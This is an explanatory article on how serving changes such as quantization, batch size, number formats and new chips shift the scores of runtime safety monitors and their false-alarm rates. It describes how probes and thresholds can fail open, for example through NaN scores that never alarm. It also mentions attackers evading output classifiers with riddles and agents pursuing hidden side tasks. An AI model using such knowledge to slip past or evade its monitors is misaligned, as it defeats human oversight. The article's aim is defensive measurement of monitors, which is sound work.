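# Harmless serving changes and false alarms in runtime monitors of AI models

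## What runtime monitors read and what can change beneath them

A runtime monitor is a program that watches a large language model while it answers requests and raises an alarm when something looks deceptive or unsafe. Some monitors read the model's input and output text, while others read the numbers the model computes in between. AI companies run monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not work reliably enough on its own. Companies can set an alarm to block the answer, send the conversation to a slower and more expensive check, or just leave a record for staff.

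Engineers build a monitor around a model running on particular hardware and software, which later change. The operator might store the model's weights with fewer bits to save money, move to newer chips, or install a faster version of some routine. The model stays the same for most purposes, but the numbers inside it change slightly. A monitor that reads those numbers may start flagging harmless requests that it used to pass, or passing harmful ones that it used to flag.

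### From request to answer

The serving stack is the hardware and software that run a trained model for its users. When a request arrives, the stack wraps it in a prompt template, which adds the operator's instructions and markers that show who is speaking. The tokenizer then cuts the result into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary.

The model looks up a list of numbers for each token and passes these lists through its layers in order. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, has 32 layers. The list the model computes for one token inside one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary on how well it would fit next. The sampler picks the token with the highest score if the temperature is zero, and otherwise draws one at random, with better odds for higher scores.

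The stack then adds the chosen token to the sequence, and the model computes the next one. This repeats until the answer ends, when the tokenizer turns the tokens back into text. The loop matters for monitoring because a tiny numerical difference can make the sampler choose a different token, and every later token and activation is then computed from different text.

### Where monitors read

A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on labelled activations to detect one property, such as deception or a harmful request. The simplest kind, the linear probe, computes a score *s* from an activation **x**:

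*s* = **w** · **x** + *b*

Training finds the weights **w** and the constant *b* that best separate harmful examples from harmless ones. A probe takes very little extra compute, since the model already computes **x**. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that running a second language model as the monitor could double the cost of serving.

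Some probes read only the prompt. Others score the answer token by token as the model generates it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a probe of the second kind at the AI company Anthropic. They train it on scores averaged over a sliding window of tokens, so that one token with a very high score does not get the whole exchange flagged. The text that a prompt probe reads is fixed by the user's message and the template. A probe on generated tokens reads text chosen by the sampler, so a serving change can affect its score by changing the text as well as the arithmetic.

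An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. It learns what normal activations or outputs look like and flags any that are far from them. For instance, it may measure the distance from a new activation to its nearest few neighbours in a stored collection. But a new number format can also make activations look unusual. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), nearest-neighbour detectors may be affected most, because rounding noise changes the order of neighbours that are almost equally far away.

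The last kind of monitor, a text classifier, reads text rather than the monitored model's activations. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for prompts and another for outputs. Attackers got past the output classifier by having the model answer in riddles or code words, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" that reads each stretch of the answer together with the prompt. A change to the monitored model's serving stack affects a text classifier only if it alters the text. But the classifier is usually a language model with its own serving stack, and changes to that stack can also change its scores.

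### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most of these monitors give each case a score and raise an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Suppose a monitor with a threshold of 12 gives ten harmless prompts the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11 and 14, and four harmful prompts the scores 10, 13, 16 and 18.

The monitor flags one of the ten harmless prompts (the one at 14), so its false-positive rate is 10%. It flags three of the four harmful prompts, so its true-positive rate is 75%. These two rates are its operating point.

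AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random harmful case scores above a random harmless one. Here there are 4 × 10 = 40 pairs to compare, and the harmful prompt scores higher in 37 of them, which gives 37/40 = 0.925. The threshold plays no part in the calculation. So look at what happens if a serving change moves every score by the same amount while the threshold stays at 12:

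| | False-positive rate | True-positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first deployed | 10% | 75% | 0.925 |
| Every score 3 higher | 20% | 100% | 0.925 |
| Every score 3 lower | 0% | 50% | 0.925 |

The operating point has moved a lot, but AUROC hasn't changed. In each of the two shifted rows, one harmless prompt and one harmful prompt get a different verdict from before (a verdict flip). Shire and Kim (2026) name the two outcomes in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. A monitor "fails closed" when the share of harmless prompts it flags at least doubles, and "fails open" when that share falls to half or less. They studied frozen probes, whose weights and threshold stay fixed while the model changes.

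Real deployments aim for much lower false-positive rates than 10%. Shire and Kim set their thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic in a shadow deployment. That is 500 flags per million exchanges, and a shift that doubled the rate would add another 500.

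### Monitors in production

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and only for the prompt. The researchers chose a design that takes a weighted average of per-token scores over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average, so a short harmful passage can still produce a high score in a very long prompt.

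They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates. The weights were 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a harmless security question that resembles an attack. False alarms on ordinary traffic have the largest weight because attacks are rare in real traffic and the company wants almost no false alarms for ordinary users. On test data, the selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% of the harmless security questions. It missed 8.58% of short attack prompts and 42.46% of attacks that another Gemini model had disguised as stories.

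The researchers also tried a cascade, in which the probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. This work informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (the same model with two levels of safeguards) describes a similar arrangement. A probe screens all traffic for cyber misuse and escalates suspicious exchanges to a trained language-model classifier. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then handles the flagged request. Anthropic also put nearly the same safeguards on Opus 4.8 for a public bug bounty. It could reuse the text classifier unchanged, but it had to train a new probe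 on Opus 4.8's activations from the same data. For the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic used probes to monitor three categories of cyber misuse without blocking anything, so as not to hinder the vetted security teams who had access.

Deception probes need different training data, because someone has to establish that the model said something it "knew" to be false. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in which this can be judged from the conversation alone, by checking whether the model's statement contradicts a fact given earlier. About three quarters come from existing datasets, with an added follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", and an honest or dishonest reply. Another 18% come from models playing deception games, or answering under instructions, pressure or a disreputable persona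 that led them to lie.

The probe scores a conversation by comparing its readings when the reply to such a follow-up question is "Yes" with its readings when the reply is "No". On SHADE-Arena, a test in which AI agents carry out a hidden side task, the best probes reached an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. The result is impressive, but most of the training data is artificial and only 5.5% of the transcripts contain any reasoning by the model. AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a fixed threshold would produce on a company's own traffic.

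### What can change in the serving stack

| Change | Step it touches | What monitors then read |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization (storing weights, and sometimes activations, with fewer bits) | The calculations in the layers | Shifted activations, and sometimes different text |
| Kernels (the low-level programs that carry out single operations) and batch size | The order of additions within a layer | Slightly different activations, and now and then a different token |
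| Number format (fp32, fp16 or bf16) | Rounding in the layers | The same, with more noise where the format keeps fewer fraction bits |
| Hardware | The choice of kernels, and so the rounding | The same kind of noise as with new kernels |
| Tokenizer or prompt template | The input to the first layer | Different tokens or positions, and so different activations throughout |
| Sampling settings | The choice of the next token | Unchanged activations on the prompt, but different generated text |

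Batch size is the only one of these that can change without anyone deciding to change it. The stack groups requests that arrive together into batches whose size varies with traffic. Rounding depends on the order in which the chip adds numbers, and that order can depend on the batch. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) observed in *MarginGate* that even at temperature zero, a model can give different tokens for the same request depending on whether it runs alone or in a larger batch. A batch-invariant stack avoids this problem because it gives a request the same numerical result whatever else is in the batch.

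Templates can also remove text from a conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that the default templates of the open models Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 drop earlier blocks of the model's reasoning, while the template of Kimi K3 keeps them. An operator who switched from one behaviour to the other would give the probe a different token sequence for the same conversation. Changing the tokenizer is a bigger step. The model has learned its numbers for each entry in the old vocabulary, so a new tokenizer normally comes with a new version of the model. Of the model updates that Shire and Kim list, only one changes the vocabulary, from 32,000 entries to 32,768.

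New model versions and fine-tuning change the weights through further training, so they go beyond changes to the serving stack, but they are a useful comparison. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that probe performance on a set of safe and unsafe prompts dropped much more after fine-tuning a model to refuse than after quantization alone.

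### Harmless and real shifts

A serving change is harmless if it doesn't change the model's tendency to behave unsafely, meaning that the model helps with attacks, deceives people or breaks rules no more often than before across the requests users actually send. A real shift is a change in that tendency.

The definition concerns rates over many requests, so individual answers may differ. Khatri separates perturbations that move the activations without changing any decision from "behaviourally consequential" ones, which change a choice such as the next token. In a third case, the number format cannot hold the activations and the output is garbage. A consequential change in this sense can still be harmless. If a model begins a recipe with "Start by" where it used to write "First", the rest of the answer may differ without making anyone less safe.

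The kind of change also doesn't determine whether it is harmless. Quantization might weaken a model's refusals or leave them intact. Raising the temperature doesn't change the weights, but it can make a rare unsafe continuation more likely, which is a real shift in the model's behavior.

Activations alone can't show whether a serving change is harmless. A probe that detects harmful requests picks up whether the model represents a request as harmful, but the model can do so and still comply. Shire and Kim cite a study of compressed models in which a frozen probe's AUROC held up, but this did not establish that the compressed model still refused. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* explains that an updated model may also still encode the difference between safe and unsafe while the old probe no longer reads it reliably. Probe scores can therefore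 stay steady while behaviour gets worse, or move while behaviour stays the same. To tell whether behaviour has changed, someone has to run the old and new configurations on the same requests and judge what the model does.

A monitor can also err in either direction, missing attacks or flagging harmless prompts. In their work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested the probes on very long ones, so the input changed but the serving stack did not. One probe design raised no false alarms on the long harmless prompts but missed 87.88% of the long attacks. Another caught every long attack but flagged 82.14% of the long harmless prompts.

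Some false alarms are a deliberate choice. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic accepts that its classifiers will block some benign or borderline uses in exchange for a wider safety margin. A serving change can shift that balance unintentionally. Extra false alarms show up in complaints and in the count of blocked requests, but missed detections don't appear in the alarm log, so the operator has to test for them with harmful prompts.

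## How a small numerical change moves an alarm rate

A serving change alters a probe's scores slightly. How many false alarms this adds depends heavily on whether most scores move the same way.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they round the result of almost every addition. The format bf16 has only 7 fraction bits, and between 256 and 512 it can hold only even numbers. The sum 256 + 1 falls halfway between two of these, and the usual rule for ties picks the one whose last bit is zero, which is 256. So the answer depends on the order of the additions:

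(256 + 1) + 1 → 256 + 1 → 256

256 + (1 + 1) → 256 + 2 → 258

In fp16 and fp32 both orders give 258, because these formats have more fraction bits. They still round, but by less. In the standard model of rounding, which *CertiSum* (2026) sets out, the computer returns

fl(*a* + *b*) = (*a* + *b*)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ *u*

where *u* is 1/256 for bf16, 1/2048 for fp16 and about 1/17,000,000 for fp32. Each addition has its own δ, so a different order can lead to a different total error.

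Language models do this kind of sum constantly, since each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is the sum of hundreds or thousands of products. Kernels usually keep the running total in fp32 even when the inputs are in a 16-bit format, according to *Numerical accuracy* (2026), a documentation page for the widely used machine-learning library PyTorch. This makes the order matter much less, but it can still affect the result because the kernel then rounds the total to bf16 before the next operation. Suppose one order gives a total of 256.99997 and another gives 257.00003. These round to 256 and 258, so a difference of 0.00006 becomes a difference of 2. Most totals aren't that close to the halfway point between two bf16 numbers, so both orders usually round to the same number. But some newer chips also round a few of the intermediate totals to 16 bits to save time.

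### What changes the order

A graphics processor (GPU) is fast because it does many calculations at once, but a matrix multiplication for a small batch may not have enough separate sums to keep the whole chip busy. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a common remedy called split-K, in which the kernel cuts each long sum into pieces, adds up the pieces in parallel, and then adds the subtotals. Whether it does this, and how many pieces it makes, depends on the shape of the batch. Most serving stacks therefore lack batch invariance, so a request can get slightly different activations at a busy time of day than at a quiet one.

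Willison (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes the argument by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab that results vary because changes in server load change the batch size. People often blame parallel processors for finishing in an unpredictable order, but a typical pass through a language model contains hardly any operations whose result depends on which processor finishes first. Batch size also affects models running on other kinds of chip.

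Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, reached the same conclusion by experiment. Repeated runs gave bit-identical results when the GPU type, software, number format and batch size stayed the same, even on different physical cards. The only exceptions were some integer-quantized models that used a kernel in which subtotals could arrive in any order. Changing the text of the other requests in the batch never affected the results for the request under study. For prompts above roughly 4,000 tokens, changing the batch size did not change the results of prompt processing either, apparently because the software used the same kernel for every batch size.

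A software update can change the order of additions if it brings in a kernel that divides the sums differently. New hardware can also change it, because part of the order is built into the chip. For example, the matrix units of NVIDIA's A100 add eight bf16 products to the running total at a time, and no program can rearrange those eight. NVIDIA warns that the same function may not give bit-identical results on different chip architectures.

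Fuadi, Tian and colleagues (2026) isolated this hardware effect in *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* by running the same matrix multiplication on an NVIDIA chip and an AMD chip. With each company's own kernels, more than nine in ten outputs differed. Fixing the order of the larger blocks didn't help. Every output matched when the researchers avoided the matrix units and added the products one at a time, but that would be far too slow for serving a model, so an operator who changes vendor has to expect some differences. *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) reports that chips also differ in how they round and in the width of their running totals, even between generations from one vendor.

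An operator can at least remove the effect of batch size by installing kernels that always add numbers in the same order. These tend to be slower because they can't use optimizations such as split-K. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of about 34% with two of its attention kernels. The slowdown may be shrinking, as DeepSeek claims, according to Cankaya, that its batch-invariant kernels add very little overhead.

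### Errors that are the same for every request

Quantization, by contrast, is done once, and the resulting errors in the weights stay in the model for every request. If quantization turns a weight of 0.23 into 0.20, and the number that weight multiplies averages 4 across requests, the product is too low by 0.12 on average. Changing the batch size or repeating a request does not remove this error.

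More generally, if a layer multiplies its input **x** by a table of weights *W*, and quantization changes *W* to *W* + *E*, the output changes by *E***x**. Writing **x̄** for the average input, this change has two parts:

*E***x** = *E***x̄** + *E*(**x** − **x̄**)

The first part is the same for all requests, while the second varies. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) separates quantization error in the same way and also covers the fixed offset that some quantizers add to each channel. If the constant part points towards the harmful side of a probe, it raises every score, but it could just as well lower every score or hardly affect them. The sign and size depend on the weights and the probe, so an operator can't tell just from knowing that a model runs in 4 bits whether to expect more alarms or fewer.

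Quantization errors are also larger. When Cankaya compared sources of numerical difference, quantization format and numerical precision had the largest effects, followed by attention kernel and then GPU type. Batch size had one of the smallest effects.

Some of the other changes are at least partly systematic, though. On AMD's MI300 chips, a fast mode for fp32 matrix multiplication always rounds the running total down, as PyTorch's documentation explains, and this gives a small negative bias that NVIDIA chips don't have. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) criticises the common assumption that rounding errors are independent, because a single request and a batch may go through different kernels whose results differ in a consistent way.

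Khatri found no sign of a steady drift when only the batch size changed. The activations at batch sizes 4, 8 and 16 were all about equally far from one another, as they would be if each batch size gave a fresh draw of random noise. If larger batches had pushed activations steadily in one direction, the distance from 4 to 16 would have been the sum of the distances from 4 to 8 and from 8 to 16. The batches were small by production standards, so larger ones might behave differently.

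### From an activation to a verdict

With **h** for the activation it reads, a linear probe's score is *s* = **w** · **h** + *b*. If a serving change turns **h** into **h** + **d**, the new score is

**w** · (**h** + **d**) + *b* = *s* + **w** · **d**

The weights and the constant *b* don't change, so the score moves by exactly **w** · **d**. The verdict flips only if this moves the score across the threshold *T*, which can't happen if the old score was further than |**w** · **d**| from *T*.

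Much of **d** usually has no effect on the score, because the probe responds only to the part that lies along **w**. In the notation of geometry,

|**w** · **d**| = ‖**w**‖ ‖**d**‖ |cos θ|

where θ is the angle between the two. An activation in a typical 7-billion-parameter model is a list of 4,096 numbers, and in a space with that many dimensions two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. Shire and Kim calculate that |cos θ| averages about 0.0125, so only about an eightieth of a random change counts. Real rounding noise isn't spread evenly over all directions. Khatri found that it tends to be largest where the activations already vary most, and a probe may well use those directions. The eightieth is therefore only a rough guide. But the noise also grew little from layer to layer, so a probe on a deep layer isn't much worse off than one on an early layer.

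Whether the changes move scores in the same direction matters more. If a probe's scores for harmless requests follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a threshold of 2.326 flags 1% of those requests, or 10,000 in a million. Only about 0.27% of the scores are within 0.05 of the threshold.

Now suppose a move from fp32 to a coarser format adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each score. Out of a million harmless requests, about 570 that used to pass now raise an alarm, and about 490 that used to raise one now pass. That makes more than 1,000 verdict flips but only about 80 extra alarms. If both configurations are equally noisy, as when only the batch size changes, there are no extra alarms on average, because the spread of the scores stays the same.

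A systematic shift of the same size raises the alarm rate much more, because all the flips go in the same direction and don't cancel out. If every score rises by 0.05, about 1,400 more harmless requests reach the threshold and none drop below it.

### From scores to an alarm rate

The false-positive rate after a change can be estimated from just the new mean μ and standard deviation σ of the harmless scores. Subtracting μ from a score and dividing by σ gives a standard bell-curve variable *z*. The score reaches the threshold exactly when *z* reaches (*T* − μ)/σ, so

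false-positive rate = P(*z* ≥ (*T* − μ)/σ) = 1 − Φ((*T* − μ)/σ)

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The new mean depends on the average of **w** · **d** over harmless requests. The standard deviation can grow because **w** · **d** varies between requests, especially if the scores that were already high rise the most.

With the threshold at 2.326, if the scores shift up by 0.3, the cut-off on the standard curve falls to 2.326 − 0.3 = 2.026, and the alarm rate more than doubles, from 1% to about 2.1%. If the standard deviation also grows to 1.1, the cut-off falls to 2.026/1.1 = 1.842, and the rate rises to about 3.3%. Neither change would look large on a plot of the scores.

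The same shift has a greater relative effect on a stricter threshold, because a bell curve falls off faster and faster towards its edge. This table gives the number of alarms per million harmless requests for thresholds that originally flag 5%, 1% and 0.1%:

| Harmless scores | *T* = 1.645 | *T* = 2.326 | *T* = 3.090 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, sd 1 (as first deployed) | 50,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
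| Mean 0.3, sd 1 | 89,000 | 21,400 | 2,600 |
| Mean 0.3, sd 1.1 | 111,000 | 32,800 | 5,600 |

In the last row, alarms slightly more than double at the loosest threshold but become 5.6 times as common at the strictest. Companies choose strict thresholds to avoid flagging ordinary users, so they face the largest relative changes. A fall in the scores has the reverse effect. A shift of −0.3 with no change in spread cuts the 1% rate to about 0.4%, and the operator may welcome the drop in alarms without noticing that the probe now misses more attacks.

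Real scores don't follow a bell curve exactly, and the fit is often worst at the far edge, which is the part that matters here. Shire and Kim tested seven model updates, two of them on a second dataset as well, and the 99th percentile of harmless scores was higher than the bell-curve value in eight of the nine tests. The operator can avoid assuming a bell curve by using the old scores themselves. If each new score is *k* times the old one plus *m*, then a request reaches *T* exactly when its old score was at least (*T* − *m*)/*k*. With *m* = 0.3 and *k* = 1.1, the operator would count how many stored harmless scores were at or above 1.842. This still assumes that one shift and one stretch describe the whole change, which would not hold for an update that affects only some topics.

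### Why AUROC can hide the problem

AUROC stays the same when every score moves by the same amount, as the earlier worked example showed. Multiplying every score by a positive *k* doesn't change it either, because every harmful request that scored above a harmless one still does.

To put numbers on this, give harmful requests a mean score of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in the example above. For two bell curves, AUROC is Φ of the difference in means divided by the square root of the summed variances:

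| | As first deployed | After shift of 0.3 and stretch of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless mean and sd | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 1.1 |
| Harmful mean and sd | 3 and 1 | 3.6 and 1.1 |
| False-positive rate at 2.326 | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| True-positive rate at 2.326 | 75% | 88% |
| AUROC | Φ(3/√2) = 0.983 | Φ(3.3/(1.1 × √2)) = 0.983 |

The probe now catches more attacks and raises over three times as many false alarms. An operator who checked only AUROC would miss both changes.

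Varshney demonstrated the same thing on constructed data. Shifting the scores left AUROC unchanged to within machine precision, but accuracy at the old threshold fell from 73.5% to 55%, not far above guessing. Because the scores were artificial, we can't infer from them how often a real serving change has this effect. But Shire and Kim found large threshold failures after real model updates, even though AUROC stayed nearly constant.

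AUROC changes when harmful and harmless scores become harder to tell apart. Varshney calls this attenuation, and in the constructed data it changed AUROC by up to 0.13. But AUROC gives little weight to the small group of harmless requests that determine the alarm rate. Suppose 1% of harmless requests jump from ordinary scores to very high ones. They appear in only 1% of the harmful-harmless pairs that AUROC compares, so AUROC can fall by at most 0.01. If the threshold previously flagged 1% of harmless requests, false alarms double.

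### Why the next token is more fragile

The margin argument also applies to the model's choice of the next token. At temperature zero, that choice can change when the numerical disturbance is larger than the gap between the top two scores. Near-ties are common because a vocabulary has around 100,000 entries and many sentences can continue equally well with either of two words. A probe makes a two-way decision, and a well-trained one leaves most requests far from its threshold. In Khatri's experiments, changing the batch size in bf16 altered the first generated token about fifteen times as often as it flipped a probe's decision on the same prompt. However, these probes detected spam and film-review sentiment, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict thresholds and harder cases to have smaller margins.

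*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a near-tie. In one run, the model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have". In another run on the same question, it assigned 46.64% to "know" and 46.65% to "have", so the sampler chose "have" instead.

The difference between two tokens' scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. In the first run the difference was about 0.125, and in the second it was almost zero. Neighbouring bf16 numbers between 16 and 32 are exactly 0.125 apart. If the two scores were in that range, a single rounding step was enough to change the word.

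Above temperature zero, the sampler uses a random number to choose each token, and rounding changes the token only if that number lands very close to the boundary between two tokens. But the serving stack normally draws new random numbers on each run, so the text differs between runs even without a serving change.

Once one token has changed, the model computes everything after it from different text. Gond and colleagues ran the same requests through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone and then in batches of varying size. The two answers to a request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference. After that, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

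For a probe that reads generated tokens, **d** then comes from processing different tokens and is much larger than a rounding error. At an early layer of the models Khatri studied, rounding noise was about 0.3% of the length of an activation, while processing a different token changed the activation by roughly its whole length. A large margin gives much less protection against a change of that size. The monitor may also read a different number of tokens, since one answer can be longer than the other.

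A serving change that alters a model's text does not necessarily make the text more suspicious. If the model words the same harmless recipe differently, the probe's score may rise or fall, and over many requests these changes can largely cancel out. Khatri found that verdicts flipped in each direction about equally often, even when the text had changed. A monitor of generated text can therefore reverse many individual verdicts after a serving change while its total number of alarms stays almost the same.

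## Experiments that change arithmetic, hardware or sampling

If the margin argument is right, rounding alone should rarely flip a probe's verdict, and changed text should flip it much more often. Several researchers have tested this by keeping a model's weights fixed and changing the batch size, number format, chip or sampling settings.

### Probes under new batch sizes and number formats

Khatri, of the company Wrynx, ran the most direct test on three small open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. Khatri ran each model with batches of 4, 8 and 16 requests, in fp32, fp16 and bf16. The probes had two tasks, telling positive film reviews from negative ones and spam messages from ordinary ones.

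Each model read a text and then generated 20 tokens at temperature zero. Khatri saved activations from four layers at the last prompt token and at generated tokens 5, 10 and 20. For every combination of model, task, format, layer and position, Khatri trained one linear probe and two small neural networks. This would have given 864 probes, but Gemma failed in fp16, which left 768. Khatri trained them all on activations at batch size 4, then froze them and tested them on the other configurations.

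To count verdict flips, Khatri ran the same probe on the same example under two configurations and compared the answers. This table pools all the pairs of configurations, with 488,070 comparisons at each position:

| Position the probe reads | Verdicts that flip | Flips where the text matched | Flips where the text diverged | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
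| Generated token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Generated token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Generated token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

About one in 1,300 verdicts (0.076%) flipped at the prompt, compared with about one in 36 at token 20. When the models ran in fp32 and only the batch size changed, none of the 201,960 verdicts flipped at any position.

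### Changed text or changed arithmetic

Khatri had saved the model's scores for every vocabulary entry, but not the generated tokens. Because the temperature was zero, these scores showed which token each run had chosen, so Khatri could sort the examples by whether the two runs had the same tokens at every recorded position.

About a fifth of the examples had diverged, and they accounted for roughly 96% of the flips at token 20. Where the text matched, the flip rate was about 0.15%, not much higher than at the prompt. Some of those flips may also come from changed text, because two runs could differ at token 7, say, and agree again by token 10 without Khatri's records showing it.

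The diverged examples do not seem to have been harder to classify. In the prompt row of the table, where the text was still identical in both runs, verdicts on the examples that later diverged flipped in only 0.11% of cases. The probes were also about as accurate on the diverged text as on the matched text. Their verdicts sometimes differed after divergence because the text was different in each run.

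The kind of change affects how often this happens:

| What differs between the runs | Different token at position 20 | Flips at the prompt | Flips at token 20 | Flips at token 20 where the text diverged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in fp32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | none diverged |
| Batch size, in fp16 | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% | 15.8% |
| Batch size, in bf16 | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% | 13.2% |
| fp32 or fp16 | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% | 13.3% |
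| fp32 or bf16 | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% | 12.9% |
| bf16 or fp16 | 29.7% | 0.102% | 4.05% | 12.5% |

When the text changes, the verdict flips in about one case in seven or eight, whatever the cause (last column). The number format matters mainly because coarser rounding changes the text more often.

Changing the batch size in bf16 also has nearly as large an effect as switching from fp32 to bf16. For Gemma, where both comparisons used the same type of GPU, changing the batch size moved the prompt activations by 0.49% of their length, and switching formats moved them by 0.44%. So a company that already serves a model in bf16, with batch sizes that vary with traffic, probably gets flips at roughly this rate before it changes anything.

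### Why accuracy missed most of the flips

On a yes-or-no task, every flip either corrects a wrong verdict or makes a right one wrong, and the change in accuracy reflects only the difference between the two counts. In 1,000 examples at token 20, about 28 verdicts flip, but the number of correct verdicts typically changes by only three, as it would if 15 or 16 went from right to wrong and 12 or 13 went the other way. The change in accuracy understated the number of flips by a factor of two at the prompt and nine at token 20.

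The number of alarms also stayed steady, because changes in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. In almost half a million comparisons at token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, a net difference of 142. AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

This is fairly reassuring for an operator worried about getting many more false alarms, but a user's harmless request may still pass in the morning and trigger an alarm in the afternoon. Someone who investigates an alarm may also be unable to reproduce it. Khatri therefore recommends comparing verdicts one by one instead of relying on accuracy.

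### When the number format fails

Gemma's failure in fp16 was much more serious. Some of its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number fp16 can hold, so they overflowed, and the calculations that followed produced NaN ("not a number"), the code a computer stores when a result is undefined. At three of the four layers, every activation was NaN, and so were all the scores for the next token. Gemma ran normally in bf16 because bf16 covers about the same range as fp32.

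According to Khatri, an operator can ignore the small noise at the prompt but should measure the effect of changed text on the stack that will serve users. The operator should also check for format failures and refuse to run if there is one.

That last check is especially important for monitors. A linear probe that reads NaN activations gives a NaN score, and under the usual rules of computer arithmetic, NaN never counts as greater than or equal to a number. A monitor that raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold would therefore never raise one. Staff would probably notice the problem quickly because the model's output would also be garbage, but the alarm log would not show it.

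### How far the probe results carry over

Khatri expects safety probes to be less stable than the spam and film-review probes, and the results for these two tasks fit that expectation. At the prompt, the spam probes were right about 99% of the time and the film-review probes about 86%. At the generated tokens, accuracy changed more on film reviews, the harder task, by an average of 0.36 points compared with 0.20 on spam.

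Khatri also checked a measure closer to real use, the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and it changed by at most 0.34 points. But researchers normally compute this rate by choosing a new threshold for each run, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a frozen threshold would give.

The experiment also used small batches and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained each probe only once, so we can't compare the changes with those from retraining a probe. This is a single experiment by one author, though Khatri cites an earlier study, written with Dun Li Chan, in which batch size had little effect on the prompt activations that safety probes read.

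Nobody appears to have published a test of how often such changes flip the verdicts of deception probes. Many of these probes read the model's own answers, so changed text should affect them too. A probe that reads only the prompt, like the ones Google DeepMind built for Gemini, should be much less affected.

### Moving to a different chip

Shire and Kim tested the effect of hardware alone. They ran the same Mistral-7B v0.1 weights on two NVIDIA chips, the V100 and the newer A100, and compared the activations at 17 layers. The activations matched bit for bit at only one layer. Before the test, Shire and Kim had set a limit of 0.0001 on the difference at each layer, and the measured differences exceeded it.

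But the false-positive rate hardly changed. The ratio of the rate on one chip to the rate on the other was between 0.9995 and 1.0029 at all 17 layers. If a probe flagged 10,000 of a million harmless prompts on the first chip, the largest ratio would mean 29 more on the second. They also reshuffled the prompts 1,000 times, changing which were used to set the threshold and which to test it. The 95% ranges across these reshuffles ran from 0.986 to 1.020 at the widest, far below the doubling that Shire and Kim count as damage.

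The results were similar for the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, which superficially resemble harmful ones. The share of these prompts that the probe flagged differed between chips by at most 0.014 percentage points.

Some of the researchers' fine-tuning comparisons had used a V100 for one model and an A100 for another. Because the limit was broken, they repeated those comparisons entirely on the A100. None of the conclusions about their registered predictions changed.

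This is reassuring, but the test covered only one model and two chips from the same company. The probe used only activations from prompts, and averaging them over all the tokens in each prompt may have cancelled out some of the rounding noise. A ratio near 1 also doesn't rule out verdict flips in opposite directions that offset each other.

Khatri's results also suggest this. The two larger models needed an A100 to run in fp32 but ran on a smaller chip, the L4, in the other formats. Comparisons across the two chips gave results much like those on one chip, but the number format changed along with the chip, so these comparisons can't isolate the chip's effect.

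### How much the answers change

For monitors that read generated text, the effect of a serving change depends on how often it alters the answer. It can alter long answers most of the time.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. For one of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the text differed between configurations on over 90% of the problems in a mathematics test when the model ran in bf16, but on only 2.2% in fp32.

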